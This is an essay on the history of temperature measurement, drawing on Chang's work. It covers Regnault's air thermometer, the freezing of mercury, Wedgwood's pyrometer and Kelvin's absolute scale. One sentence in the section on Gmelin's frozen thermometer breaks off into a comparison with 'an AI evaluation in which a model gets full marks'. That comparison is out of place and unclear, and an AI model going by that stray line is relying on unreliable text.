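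Laplace first found the pressure. The repulsion between any two molecules is proportional to *c*². The pressure of one layer of gas on another also depends on how many molecules are in each layer, and so on the square of the density ρ. The pressure is therefore

*P* = *K*₁ρ²*c*².

To find the temperature, he considered how much caloric a molecule gives off. This depends on the density of the caloric around it, ρ*c*, and on the amount it has available to lose, *c*. In a gas at a steady temperature each molecule absorbs as much as it emits, so the density of caloric in the surrounding space is

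*T* = *K*₂ρ*c*².

Dividing the first equation by the second removes *c*, which nobody could measure, and leaves *P* = (*K*₁/*K*₂)ρ*T*. Since the density of a fixed amount of gas is inversely proportional to its volume *V*, this becomes *P* = *KT*/*V*. At constant pressure, the gas's volume is therefore exactly proportional to its temperature. For this reason Laplace called the air thermometer "the true thermometer of nature", a phrase that appears in NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature*.

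The derivation depends on premises that nobody could test. No experiment had detected caloric in the space between molecules or measured how strongly two particles of caloric repel each other, which Laplace needed to know for quantitative calculations. He could also have got a different scale by defining temperature as some other function of the density of caloric. Physicists later abandoned caloric, but they still use the ideal-gas law, which has the same form as his final equation. That the equation turned out to be correct would not have helped anyone in 1821 tell whether air was the right choice.

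Dixon gave an example of how such reasoning could mislead. Some physicists had assumed that a gas expands in proportion to the heat it receives. By Gay-Lussac's figures, a gas expands by 1/266⅔ of its volume at 0 °C for each degree of warming, so they inferred that a gas at −266⅔ °C would contain no heat. Nicolas Clément and Charles Desormes reached the same figure from specific heats, which seemed to confirm it. Dixon attributed the match to accident, because later experiments had shown that both arguments rested on unfounded hypotheses.

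### Regnault's test of comparability

Victor Regnault approached the problem without a theory of heat. The French government had commissioned him to measure the properties of steam for engine builders, and he needed reliable temperatures well above 100 °C. Alcohol boils at about 78 °C under ordinary pressure and was of little use there, so he had to choose between mercury and air. He published his case for air in 1847, in what *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* identifies as the fourth memoir of his *Relation des Expériences*.

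Regnault asked whether any two thermometers of the same type would give the same reading in the same bath, even if they differed in some detail that was not supposed to matter. He called this property comparability. A type that lacks it cannot be a reliable measure of temperature, because when two thermometers disagree, at least one must be wrong.

For mercury he varied the glass. He marked mercury thermometers of four kinds of glass at the fixed points and compared them with an air thermometer at higher temperatures. NYU's slides give the readings in °C:

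| Thermometer | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
| Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | 100.00 | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
| Mercury in ordinary glass | 100.00 | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
| Mercury in green glass | 100.00 | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
| Mercury in Swedish glass | 100.00 | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

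Mercury can be rejected without relying on the air readings, because two mercury thermometers disagreed under the same conditions. At the highest temperature, the crystal one read 360.50 degrees and the ordinary glass one 354.00. Dixon adds that even a single mercury thermometer did not always give the same readings after being heated strongly.

The glass bulb of a mercury thermometer expands along with the mercury, so the column shows only the difference between the two expansions. Kinds of glass differ in how much they expand and in how that expansion changes at high temperatures. By Dixon's figures, mercury expands by 1 part in 5,550 for each degree Celsius and air by about 1 part in 273, some twenty times as much. The same irregularity in the glass therefore causes about a twentieth as much error in an air thermometer as in a mercury one.

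For air, Regnault varied the density of the gas. Dixon describes the type of apparatus. A glass bulb of dry air is connected by a thin tube to a column of mercury. As the bulb warms, the experimenter adjusts the column to keep the volume of the air constant, and the height of the mercury gives the pressure. The pressure then indicates the temperature. Regnault filled one such instrument, A, to a pressure of 762.75 millimetres of mercury at the ice point and another, A′, to only 583.07 millimetres, and put both through the same series of temperatures:

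| Thermometer A (°C) | Thermometer A′ (°C) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 95.57 | 95.57 | 0.00 |
| 155.99 | 155.82 | 0.17 |
| 212.25 | 212.27 | 0.02 |
| 239.17 | 239.21 | 0.04 |
| 281.07 | 280.85 | 0.22 |
| 339.68 | 339.39 | 0.29 |

The air thermometers differed by at most 0.29 degrees, and Regnault concluded that the air thermometer was perfectly comparable, which is a little strong. Near 150 °C, the mercury thermometers differed by 0.6 degrees and the air thermometers by 0.17, a modest contrast. The contrast was much larger near 350 °C, where the mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees and the air thermometers by about 0.3. Regnault announced that he would use only the air thermometer for temperatures above 100 °C.

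Regnault also compared air with other gases. Hydrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers agreed with air to within about 0.2 degrees up to about 325 °C. A thermometer filled with another gas read 136.78 when air read 137.24, and 317.73 when air read 320.68, a difference of 2.95 degrees. NYU's slides label this gas "sulfuric acid", but sulphuric acid is a liquid at ordinary temperatures. The gas was almost certainly sulphur dioxide, which was called sulphurous acid in the nineteenth century. Dixon reports Regnault's measurements on sulphurous acid and groups it with the gases that are easiest to compress.

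The sulphur dioxide thermometer gave different readings from the air thermometer because sulphur dioxide's expansion did not exceed air's by a constant percentage. Measured by the air thermometer, its average rate of expansion fell as the temperature rose. Greater expansion alone would not have caused the difference. Each gas thermometer is marked at 0 and 100, so a gas that always expanded 5 per cent more than air would give identical readings.

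These results also refuted the old argument for gases. Dixon concluded that the law of equal expansion was only approximate, so the air thermometer belonged "to the same class" as thermometers made with other substances. He still recommended it as the standard because it was the most sensitive and worked over the widest range. But he said the choice had to be to some extent arbitrary, and that physicists still had no instrument whose readings were proportional to the heat causing them.

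### One value at a time

Regnault's test relies on the assumption that a real property has at most one value at any one place and time. Chang calls this the principle of single value. Without it, the readings of 360.50 and 354.00 would not count against mercury, because the bath might have had both temperatures.

Chang argues that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle. The claim that a bath has two temperatures at once is not a contradiction like "some bachelors are married". Experiments cannot confirm the principle either, because people already use it to interpret them. If two thermometers disagree, we conclude that one of them is faulty or that one side of the bath is hotter, never that the water has two temperatures. Chang calls such assumptions ontological principles. We keep them because we can't accept as real anything that violates them.

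He accepts that these principles may be false, just as human senses may be poorly suited to registering the world as it is. He thinks we should try to improve them instead of giving them up. Giving up the principle here would lead back to operationalism, with a separate quantity for every kind of glass. Mapping Ignorance describes comparability as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity.

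### Why fewer assumptions made a stronger test

De Luc and Regnault both tested thermometers by finding one temperature in two ways and checking whether the results matched. Chang calls this overdetermination. Agreement supports the assumptions behind the results, and disagreement counts against them. How much we learn from a disagreement depends on how many assumptions there are.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with the other assumptions needed to derive a prediction from it. De Luc's gap between 38.6 and 40, for example, might mean that mercury expands unevenly, that the specific heat of water varies, or that heat escaped from the vessel. A defender of spirit could still argue for it by claiming that the specific heat of water varies, as long as he accepted the 49 per cent fall described above.

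Regnault compared observed readings with each other, so he did not have to calculate what the temperature should have been. Chang calls this approach minimalist overdetermination because it removes every assumption the test can do without. Regnault had not used a theory of heat, so nobody could defend the mercury thermometers by revising one when their readings disagreed by 6.5 degrees.

Regnault still had to assume that both thermometers were at the same temperature and that their fixed points were marked accurately, and he had to correct the air readings for the expansion of the glass bulb. Chang claims only that Regnault needed no *significant* extra hypotheses about heat and temperature.

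Chang also uses Regnault's work to argue against constructive empiricism, van Fraassen's view that science gives reliable knowledge only of what unaided human senses could perceive. On that view, a numerical temperature such as 300 °C is not observable. Chang replies that observation is any reliable way of determining something from sensation, and that it can improve gradually. Regnault looked at mercury levels and barometers, as many others had, but his test gave him a reason to trust the resulting numbers. For Chang, this made temperature more observable than before, without help from any theory.

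### The mercury thermometer inside the air thermometer

Regnault's air thermometer depended on a mercury thermometer, the type of instrument his own experiments had discredited, and this seems to undermine the whole argument. The air in the thin connecting tube stayed outside the hot bath, near room temperature. Regnault had to know its temperature to calculate the temperature of the bulb, and he measured it with the mercury thermometer.

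The calculation shows how much depended on it. Let *V* be the volume of the bulb and *v* the volume of the tube, and let *a* be the fraction by which air expands per degree, as before. The pressure is *P*₀ when the bulb is in melting ice and *P* when it is in a bath at temperature *T*. The tube is at *t*₀ during the first reading and *t* during the second. Since no air enters or leaves, and leaving out the correction for the glass,

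*P*₀ × [*V* + *v* / (1 + *at*₀)] = *P* × [*V* / (1 + *aT*) + *v* / (1 + *at*)].

The mercury thermometer supplies only *t*₀ and *t*, which appear in the terms for the small volume *v*. If the tube had a hundredth of the bulb's volume and was at 20 °C, misreading its temperature by one degree would change a reading of 300 °C by about 0.04 degrees.

Chang gives four reasons why this use of mercury was legitimate. The amount of air in the tubes was small, so any error in its temperature barely affected the result. The tubes were also fairly cool, and mercury thermometers are not badly wrong at low temperatures. Mercury and air thermometers agreed well between 0 and 100 °C and for some way above. Finally, Regnault had rejected mercury only for higher temperatures.

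His fourth reason is that Regnault was testing the final readings, and did not have to justify how he obtained them. If the mercury thermometer had introduced irregular errors, Regnault would have seen air thermometers at different densities disagree. The test would not reveal an error that shifted every air thermometer by the same amount, because the readings would still agree. The other three reasons matter more for that kind of error, since they show that it would have been tiny.

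### What comparability could not settle

Comparability can rule out a type of thermometer, but it does not guarantee that exactly one type will pass. Mercury failed, and if air had failed too, physicists would have had no standard. Two types might also have passed and still disagreed with each other. If sulphur dioxide thermometers had agreed among themselves as well as air thermometers did, the test would not have shown which of the two gases was wrong by 2.95 degrees. Chang accepts this limitation, writing that minimalism "cannot ensure the existence of a clear verdict".

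Passing also depends on which details the experimenter varies. Regnault tried different glass with mercury and different densities with air, but he had to decide when to stop varying details and how small a difference was acceptable. Mapping Ignorance attributes both decisions to trained judgement about when the agreement was good enough to support further work. Regnault thought differences of 0.2 degrees were within his experimental error, so he treated the permanent gases, those that are hard to liquefy, as interchangeable. Decades later Pierre Chappuis, working at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures with much more precise instruments, found that hydrogen and nitrogen thermometers differ systematically by about a hundredth of a degree between 0 and 100 °C.

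Even perfect agreement between air thermometers would not have shown that air expands evenly with temperature, as NYU's slides on high-temperature measurement point out. If someone relabels every air thermometer, replacing each reading *t* with *t*²/100, the fixed points stay at 0 and 100, but 50 becomes 25. Any two thermometers that agreed before still agree, so Regnault's test cannot distinguish the two scales. He also tested air only up to about 340 °C, far below the temperature of a pottery kiln or an iron furnace.

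## Extending the scale beyond the range of the first thermometers

Mercury freezes at about −38 °F (−39 °C) and boils at about 674 °F (357 °C), so a mercury thermometer cannot measure temperatures outside that range. Eighteenth-century travellers and manufacturers wanted to measure temperatures beyond both limits. Potters knew that their kilns were too hot for mercury. In extreme cold, however, thermometers kept giving readings after the mercury had begun to freeze, and for decades almost nobody noticed that these readings were false.

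### Frozen thermometers in Siberia

In the winter of 1734–35 the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin was at Yeniseisk in Siberia, on an expedition for the Russian Imperial Academy. Birds dropped out of the air, and his mercury thermometer fell to −120 °F, lower than anyone had seen before. Gmelin trusted the thermometer over his own sense of the cold because it was "not subject to the same deception as the senses".

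The army physician Charles Blagden collected and explained many such reports in *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* (1783). Mercury contracts as it freezes by about as much as liquid mercury would if it cooled by 500 °F. By the Royal Society committee's figure of one part in 11,500 per degree, this is about 4 per cent of its volume. When the mercury in Gmelin's bulb began to freeze, the column fell as if the air had become far colder, although the air was probably only a few degrees below −39 °F. The thermometer gave no obvious sign that it had run out of range, unlike an AI evaluation in which a model gets full marks.

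Some of the readings puzzled Gmelin. In November 1737 his thermometer stood at −46 °F for two days, dropped to −108 °F at noon, and half an hour later read −19 °F. Blagden worked out that the thread of mercury in the tube had frozen and stuck at −46. When the weather turned milder, the thread melted and ran down into the space that the shrunken mercury had left in the bulb, which produced the lowest reading. The rest of the mercury then melted, expanded and rose.

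Gmelin had already had a chance to discover the mistake. At Yakutsk the previous winter a colleague, apparently the astronomer Louis de l'Isle de la Croyère, sent him a note saying that the mercury in his barometer had frozen. Gmelin saw that the column had broken into little cylinders, but he blamed moisture left over from cleaning, because the same mercury, once dried, stayed liquid at much lower thermometer readings. He was therefore relying on the faulty thermometer to dismiss the evidence against it.

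### Measuring mercury's freezing point

In December 1759, Joseph Adam Braun, a professor in St Petersburg, accidentally froze mercury while testing how much cold he could produce by mixing nitric acid with ice. The air was at −34 °F, and the mixture brought his thermometer down to −69 °F. He nearly stopped there, satisfied with the record. He tried again, using snow when he ran out of crushed ice, and the thermometer fell to −100, −244 and finally −352 °F. When he took it out, the bulb was intact, but the mercury did not move for more than twelve minutes. Eleven days later he broke the bulb of another thermometer and found a solid, shining metal that flattened under a pestle.

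Braun knew that mercury shrinks when it freezes, but he still treated the readings as real temperatures, and the first estimates put mercury's freezing point five or six hundred degrees below zero. Blagden thought Braun was lucky to have used a mercury thermometer, because an alcohol one would have fallen only a few degrees in the same freezing mixture and he might have given up.

To find mercury's true freezing point, an experimenter had to keep the mercury in the thermometer from freezing. Joseph Black, a chemist at Edinburgh, and Henry Cavendish, who had chaired the Royal Society's committee on boiling water, independently thought of the same method. Both knew that water stays at one temperature while it freezes. Cavendish, in *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold* (1783), reports that he had seen melted tin and lead do the same as they hardened.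 He therefore enclosed a small mercury thermometer in a glass cylinder of mercury and had the cylinder placed in a freezing mixture. As long as the mercury in the cylinder was only partly frozen, the thermometer inside should stay at the freezing point.

Thomas Hutchins, governor of Albany Fort on Hudson Bay, carried out the experiment in December 1781. He put one mercury thermometer inside the cylinder of mercury and a second beside it, directly in the freezing mixture. *Experiments for Ascertaining the Point of Mercurial Congelation* (Black and Hutchins, 1783) gives the readings minute by minute. In fourteen minutes the unprotected thermometer fell from −60 to −448 °F, while the enclosed one stayed at −40 °F. When Hutchins took the cylinder out, the mercury in it was solid.

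Other trials went less smoothly. Liquid mercury, like water, can cool a little below its freezing point before it starts to freeze. In the second experiment, the enclosed thermometer sank to −43 °F, rose to −40 within half a minute and stayed there for seventeen minutes. In several others, the mercury inside the thermometer froze first, and the reading fell to −72 °F or lower while the mercury around it was still liquid. Hutchins also had two alcohol thermometers, which showed that the mixture was only five or six degrees colder than freezing mercury. They read about −30 °F where the mercury thermometers read −40, but even with an error of ten degrees they were accurate enough to show that the very low readings were false.

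The figure of −40 also needed correcting. When the thermometers came back to London, Cavendish tested them by the committee's method and found that one read 215.3 °F in boiling water instead of 212, because its makers had let the mercury in the stem stay too cool. Its scale therefore had 183.3 degrees between freezing and boiling water instead of 180. Its reading of −40 was 72 of its own degrees below the ice point, or about 70⅔ true degrees (72 × 180 / 183.3). Cavendish therefore put the freezing point of mercury at −38⅔ °F and rounded it to −39, about one degree below today's value.

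By 1795, *Observations on the best methods of producing artificial cold* could treat −39 °F and the freezing point of water as equally settled points on the scale. But to arrive at that figure, Cavendish had to assume without proof that mercury keeps contracting regularly until it freezes, as Mapping Ignorance points out.

### Wedgwood's clay pyrometer

The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure temperatures above the boiling point of mercury. He described his instrument to the Royal Society of London in *An Attempt to make a Thermometer* (1782). It worked because clay shrinks when fired and does not swell again as it cools. Wedgwood put a small piece of clay of standard size in the kiln, then let it cool and slid it between two straight rules set slightly closer together at one end. The more the clay had shrunk, the further it went. Marks along the rules ran from 0, roughly the temperature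 at which a red glow is visible in daylight, to 240.

These numbers had no known relation to Fahrenheit's, and they started about 480 °F above the point where mercury thermometers stopped. Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784), tried to bridge the gap with a piece of silver, which would survive both ranges. He measured its expansion in a second converging gauge made of fired clay and charcoal. The calculation went as follows:

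1. Wedgwood set the silver gauge to zero in water at 50 °F. In boiling water, 162 °F hotter, the silver had expanded by 8 divisions, so one division was worth 20¼ °F.
2. At the boiling point of mercury, which he took to be 600 °F, it had expanded by 27½ divisions. This gave 550 / 27½ = 20 °F per division, and he used that figure from then on.
3. He heated the silver in an oven with some of his clay pieces standing on it. When the clay showed 2¼ degrees, the silver showed 66 divisions, which is 50 + 66 × 20 = 1,370 °F. In a stronger fire the clay showed 6¼ degrees and the silver 92 divisions, or 1,890 °F.
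4. Four clay degrees therefore covered 520 °F, or 130 °F each, and the clay scale began at 1,370 − 2¼ × 130 = 1,077½ °F.

The conversion from clay degrees *W* to Fahrenheit degrees *F* is then

*F* = 1,077½ + 130*W*.

Cast iron melted at 130 on the clay scale, which the formula converts to 17,977 °F. The modern figure is 2,100 to 2,190 °F, so Wedgwood's figure was nearly 16,000 degrees too high.

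He found that small furnaces heated unevenly over even a few inches, so he used an oven more than five hundred times the volume of the box that held the silver. He repeated the measurements and got nearly the same results, which left him with "little apprehension of any material error". But repeating them could not reveal a mistake in the reasoning that connected the three scales.

Wedgwood attempted an independent check. Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace had just described a way to measure the heat in an object by the weight of ice it melts. Wedgwood dropped a clay piece heated in boiling water into a hollow in some ice and weighed the meltwater. In three trials he got 22 grains, 12 grains and less than three drops. The ice was soaking up meltwater, and water was refreezing around the clay, so he gave up "to my great mortification".

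### How later workers found the error

Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace* dates the first serious doubts to after Wedgwood's death in 1795, when the French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau presented a rival high-temperature thermometer that used the expansion of platinum. Other workers tried melting ice, warming cold water with a hot object, timing how long a hot object took to cool, or heating air in a vessel made of gold or platinum. NYU's slides on the third chapter of Chang's book collect the results, in °F:

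| Melting point of | Clay degrees | Wedgwood's conversion | Rival methods | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 28 | 4,717 | 1,000 to 2,233 | 1,763 |
| Copper | 27 | 4,587 | 1,450 to 2,548 | 1,984 |
| Gold | 32 | 5,237 | 1,301 to 2,590 | 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | 1,601 to 3,479 | 2,100 to 2,190 |

For every metal, the rival methods' estimates differed by more than 1,000 °F, but even the highest was more than 2,000 °F below Wedgwood's figure.

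By modern values, both links in his chain were faulty. He put the silver at 1,890 °F while it was still solid, but silver melts at 1,763 °F, so that reading was at least 127 degrees too high. He also started from a boiling point of 600 °F for mercury, which boils at 674 °F. With the correct figure, the two trials would have given 20¼ and 22.7 °F per division. Wedgwood wrote that the match between 20¼ and 20 went "even beyond my expectations", but it was largely a coincidence.

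The worse fault was the assumption that clay shrinks evenly as it heats. Wedgwood had compared clay with silver over only 4 degrees of the clay scale and extended the result in a straight line to 130. Misreading the silver by a single division in the hotter fire would have moved the melting point of cast iron by about 640 °F. Even with a perfect reading, the scale would have been wrong. The first 27 clay degrees, from red heat in daylight (about 1,036 °F by the modern figure) to melting copper, cover about 950 °F, or 35 °F each. The next 103 degrees, up to melting cast iron, cover about 200 °F at most, or 2 °F each. No straight-line formula can fit both ranges. A later conversion in NYU's table gives a reasonable melting point for copper, 2,205 °F, but still puts that of cast iron at 8,696 °F.

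Wedgwood's clay pieces showed copper melting at a slightly lower heat than silver, when copper actually melts about 220 °F higher. This made them unreliable even as a thermoscope, which ranks temperatures without assigning numbers to them. Other potters and chemists also had trouble making clay pieces that behaved like his.

### Conformity and overlap

Chang gives two conditions that a new standard should meet when it extends a concept into a new range. The first is conformity, which requires the new standard to respect any meaning the concept already has there. The second is overlap, which requires the old and new standards to give consistent results wherever both work.

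Conformity matters because people can know something about temperatures that nobody can yet measure. In January 1760 Anders Hellant, an official in Lapland, saw his thermometers fall below −238 °F, but noticed that the weather did not feel as extreme as the readings implied. He also saw the mercury drop into the bulb when he held the thermometer in front of a fire. Blagden thought Hellant should have concluded that the readings were wrong. At −40 °F house beams crack, trees split, and people struggle to protect their hands and feet. If the air had really been 200 degrees colder, Hellant could not have walked about in it, so he had good reason to reject the readings even without a thermometer that worked at that temperature.

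A strict operationalist like Bridgman could not argue like this. For him, the word "temperature" would have no meaning where mercury has frozen and no other method has replaced it, so there would be nothing for a thermometer's readings to conflict with. Chang answers with the case of Wedgwood, who felt that his scale was incomplete until he had connected it to Fahrenheit's. That makes sense only if he and his readers already believed that a kiln and a cup of tea have the same property in different amounts. In Chang's terms, they had extended the meaning of temperature to the kiln before anybody had a good way of measuring it there. The extension rested on simple beliefs about cause and effect, for example that an object left in a fire gets hotter.

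Overlap is easier to test, but passing the test proves less than it seems to. Agreement between two instruments from 50 to 600 °F shows that their readings rise together over that range. Beyond it, one of the substances may soften or expand at a different rate, which the earlier agreement would not reveal in advance. The narrower the overlap, the weaker the evidence, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Wedgwood's silver met both of Chang's conditions, at least in form, according to NYU. Chang nevertheless compares the result to "a bridge made of three twisted planks held together with a few nails".

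Other ways to extend a scale run the same risk. Guyton de Morveau's platinum thermometer is an example of what Chang calls leapfrogging, in which investigators establish a law at ordinary temperatures and assume that it holds at higher ones. Investigators can also look for one instrument that covers the whole range. Platinum comes close, but it melts at about 3,215 °F. Alcohol works at very low temperatures but agrees poorly with mercury and air at temperatures where they can be compared.

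### How poor standards support one another

Wedgwood's critics had no proven instrument to correct him with. The ice method assumed that a hot object gives up the same amount of heat for each degree it cools, and the platinum method assumed that platinum expands evenly. Regnault's work in the 1840s provided the first strong case for the air thermometer, but only up to about 340 °C. Chang concludes that each rival standard was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own", and that their main strength was "their agreement with each other".

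This looks circular, since the platinum scale is good because it agrees with the ice scale, and the ice scale is good because it agrees with the platinum scale. Chang calls this mutual grounding, and he defends it as a guide to building better standards rather than as a proof that any of them is right. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea because they can never put it in dry dock. Wedgwood's scale stood alone, while the others roughly agreed with one another. Their agreement is evidence because the methods depended on different assumptions. For Wedgwood's clay to have been right, the methods based on the expansion of platinum and the heat stored in hot metal would both have had to be wrong by thousands of degrees in the same direction. But rival values for silver ran from 1,000 to 2,233 °F, so the agreement was good enough to reject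 Wedgwood's figures but not to settle on a better one.

The best example of mutual grounding comes from the cold end of the scale. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet used a paste of solid carbon dioxide and ether, far colder than the freezing point of mercury, to compare several instruments. They included an air thermometer and a thermocouple, a junction of two metals (here bismuth and copper) that produces an electric current depending on its temperature. The current tracked the air thermometer's readings down to the temperature of the paste. The thermocouple then gave −40.5 °C for the freezing point of mercury, and six alcohol thermometers gave values within half a degree of that.

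Nobody had shown independently that air, alcohol or the electric current changed evenly with temperature in that range, but the three changed in proportion to one another. Their agreement also supported Cavendish's assumption about mercury, since his freezing point of −39 °F is −39.4 °C, about a degree from Pouillet's value. Pouillet's instruments agreed to within half a degree, but all read about one to two degrees below the modern figure of −38.8 °C.

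## Tying the scale to thermodynamics and correcting it

Regnault's air thermometers agreed with one another, but his tests could not show that air expands evenly with temperature. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, accepted the air thermometer as the best practical instrument but called its scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He wanted degrees that did not depend on air or any other substance. He rejected the simplest idea, that equal additions of heat should mark equal degrees, because the heat a body needs per degree varies. Instead, he based his scale on Carnot's theory of steam engines.

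### An engine that nobody could build

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot described an ideal engine that works between a hot reservoir and a cold one. Its cylinder holds a gas, or water and steam, under a piston, and NYU's slides on the fourth chapter of Chang's book set out its four strokes:

1. The gas touches the hot reservoir, takes in heat and expands at a constant temperature, pushing the piston up.
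2. The operator removes the hot reservoir. The gas goes on expanding without gaining or losing heat, and cools to the temperature of the cold reservoir.
3. The piston compresses the gas while it touches the cold reservoir, and the gas gives out heat at that lower temperature.
4. The operator removes the cold reservoir. Further compression warms the gas back to where it started.

The gas does more work in expanding than the piston does in compressing it, and the difference is the engine's output. Carnot proved that the work a perfect engine obtains from each unit of heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the cylinder holds air or steam. If one perfect engine did better than another between the same temperatures, it could run the worse one backwards, return all the heat to the hot reservoir and still have work left over, which is impossible.

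This gave Thomson a quantity that depended on temperature but not on any particular substance. However, Carnot's engine has no friction and perfect insulation, and it transfers heat only between bodies at the same temperature. Heat flows only when temperatures differ, so the first and third strokes would take forever.

### Thomson's two definitions

Thomson's first definition, of 1848, set the size of a degree so that one unit of heat descending through one degree in a perfect engine gives the same amount of work anywhere on the scale.

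To compare this scale with the air thermometer, Thomson used Regnault's measurements of steam. An ideal steam engine's output depends on the pressure of saturated steam and on the heat needed to make a given volume of it. Regnault had published the pressures and the heat needed to make a given weight of steam, but not its density, so Thomson estimated the density from the gas laws. He warned that the estimate might be badly wrong near 230 °C. William Steele, a Cambridge student, did the arithmetic. With the two scales matched at 0 and 100, an air thermometer reading of 20 corresponded to 22.2 on the new scale, and 200 corresponded to 180.4.

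Thomson's new scale had no lowest point. He calculated that air would shrink to nothing at −273° on the air thermometer, which corresponded to a point infinitely far down on his scale.

Thomson soon had to revise his definition. Carnot had treated heat like water passing through a waterwheel, with as much coming out as went in. The Manchester physicist James Joule argued that heat and work can be converted into each other. In 1848 Thomson thought the conversion of heat into work "probably impossible", though he admitted in a footnote on Joule's experiments that much remained a mystery. By 1851 he had changed his mind, and he credited William Rankine and Rudolf Clausius with reasoning from an axiom contrary to Carnot's.

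If part of the heat becomes work, the engine gives out less heat than it takes in, and the ratio of the two amounts can define temperature. Joule and Thomson stated this second definition in a paper of 1854, which *Free Expansion of Gases* reprints. If a perfect engine takes in heat *Q*₁ at one temperature and gives out *Q*₂ at another, then

*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂.

If a perfect engine running between boiling water and melting ice takes in 373 units of heat and gives out 273, the two temperatures are in the ratio 373 to 273, and the other 100 units have become work. For a tiny difference in temperature d*T*, the work is the fraction d*T*/*T* of the heat taken in. Zero is the temperature at which the engine would give out no heat, which makes this a ratio scale.

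Apart from its units, the first scale is the logarithm of the second. By that relation, an air reading of 200 should have become about 176 on the 1848 scale instead of 180.4. Joule and Thomson later concluded that hot steam is denser than the gas laws predict, which likely explains the gap.

A ratio of temperatures does not fix the size of a degree. Joule and Thomson saw two ways to fix it. They could assign any convenient number to a single temperature, such as that of melting ice, or they could make the interval from melting ice to boiling water 100 degrees and determine the number for melting ice by experiment. They chose the second to keep the link with existing thermometers, but wrote that the first "must be adopted ultimately".

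### The porous plug

Thomson now had a definition of temperature but no instrument that measured temperature as he had defined it. Chang says that connecting the definition to an instrument takes two steps, forming a concrete image of the abstract system and then finding real apparatus that matches the image. Until somebody does both, he argues, the concept has no values for measurements to approach, and these values "only come into being as a result of a successful operationalization".

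Thomson used a perfect gas as his image. The German physician Julius Robert Mayer had assumed that when a gas expands at constant temperature, all the heat it takes in becomes work. If that is true of a gas that also follows the gas laws exactly, a thermometer filled with it reads absolute temperature.

Joule and Thomson did not accept Mayer's assumption without evidence, and gave water as a counterexample. Below about 39 °F, water absorbs heat when compressed, whereas Mayer's assumption implies that it should give off heat.

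In 1844, Joule let air at about 21 atmospheres rush from one copper vessel into an empty one, both under water, and found no change in the water's temperature. He and Thomson later calculated that the air alone would have cooled by about 2.8 °C, but that spread over the copper and more than sixteen pounds of water, the change was 0.003 °C, too small for Joule to detect.

Their new experiment measured the temperature of the gas itself. A pump drove air through a long coil of copper pipe in a water bath, which brought the air to the temperature of the bath. The air then leaked slowly through a plug of cotton wool or silk in a boxwood nozzle an inch and a half wide, and came out at lower pressure past a thermometer. The plug let almost no heat in or out, and the air pushed no piston. A gas that obeyed Mayer's rule and the gas laws would have come out at the same temperature as it went in.

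After any change of pressure in Joule and Thomson's apparatus, the temperature of the outgoing stream fluctuated for as long as half an hour, because the wood and metal around the plug warmed and cooled. They therefore ran the pump steadily for an hour and a half or more before recording anything.

Air at about 17 °C cooled by 0.26 °C for each atmosphere of pressure it lost, and carbon dioxide cooled by 1.15 °C. At about 92 °C the effect in air was a fifth smaller, and Joule and Thomson suspected that even this figure was too large. They also reported a very slight cooling in hydrogen, from a single trial with a small pump, but their later experiments showed that this was a mistake.

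So air is not quite a perfect gas, though it is close. From the size of the cooling, they calculated how far the air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. According to their table, it reads about 0.04 degrees too high at 40 °C and 0.4 degrees too low at 300 °C.

They put melting ice at 273.7 on the new scale, with an uncertainty of two or three tenths of a degree. The true uncertainty was larger. A second analysis of eight of their experiments gave 288.82 for a bath at 16 °C, which puts melting ice at about 272.8. The modern figure lies between the two.

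### Correcting a thermometer with its own readings

The correction seems circular, because Joule and Thomson used air-thermometer readings to find the errors in those same readings. They needed temperatures to measure the cooling, and they had only ordinary thermometers whose standard was the air thermometer. In one calculation they treated air as expanding uniformly between 0 and 100 °C because it does so "by the hypothesis of the air-thermometer".

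The British physicist Hugh Callendar and the French chemist Henri Le Chatelier faced this openly, in work that NYU's slides date to 1887. They wrote the law of a real gas as

*pv* = (1 − φ)*RT*,

where *R* is a constant and φ is the small fraction by which the gas falls short of the perfect-gas law. For air, Joule and Thomson's results gave

φ = 0.001173 × (*p*/*p*₀) × (*T*₀/*T*)³,

with *p*₀ the normal atmospheric pressure and *T*₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. To find *T* one needs φ, and to find φ one needs *T*. They broke in as follows:

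1. Assume for the moment that the air thermometer's reading equals *T*, which is nearly true because φ is so small.
2. Use that value to calculate φ.
3. Put φ into the gas law and recalibrate the air thermometer.
4. Calculate φ again from the corrected readings, and repeat as often as necessary.

Chang counts this among his examples of self-correction. He adds that a small first correction does not justify stopping there, as Joule and Thomson did. One has to check that further corrections keep shrinking and that thermometers with different gases end up at the same values. But he thinks "point-by-point justification of each and every step is neither possible nor necessary".

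For air the corrections shrink very fast. *High Temperatures*, an early twentieth-century handbook on measuring heat, gives Callendar's figures for the number of degrees to add to an air thermometer's reading:

| Air reading (°C) | Thermometer at constant volume | Thermometer at constant pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.084 |
| 300 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 1.19 |

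At 300 °C the first round raises the constant-pressure reading by 0.20 degrees. That changes φ by about one part in a thousand, so the second round moves the reading by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree, too little for any instrument of the time to detect.

### Absolute temperature from any thermometer

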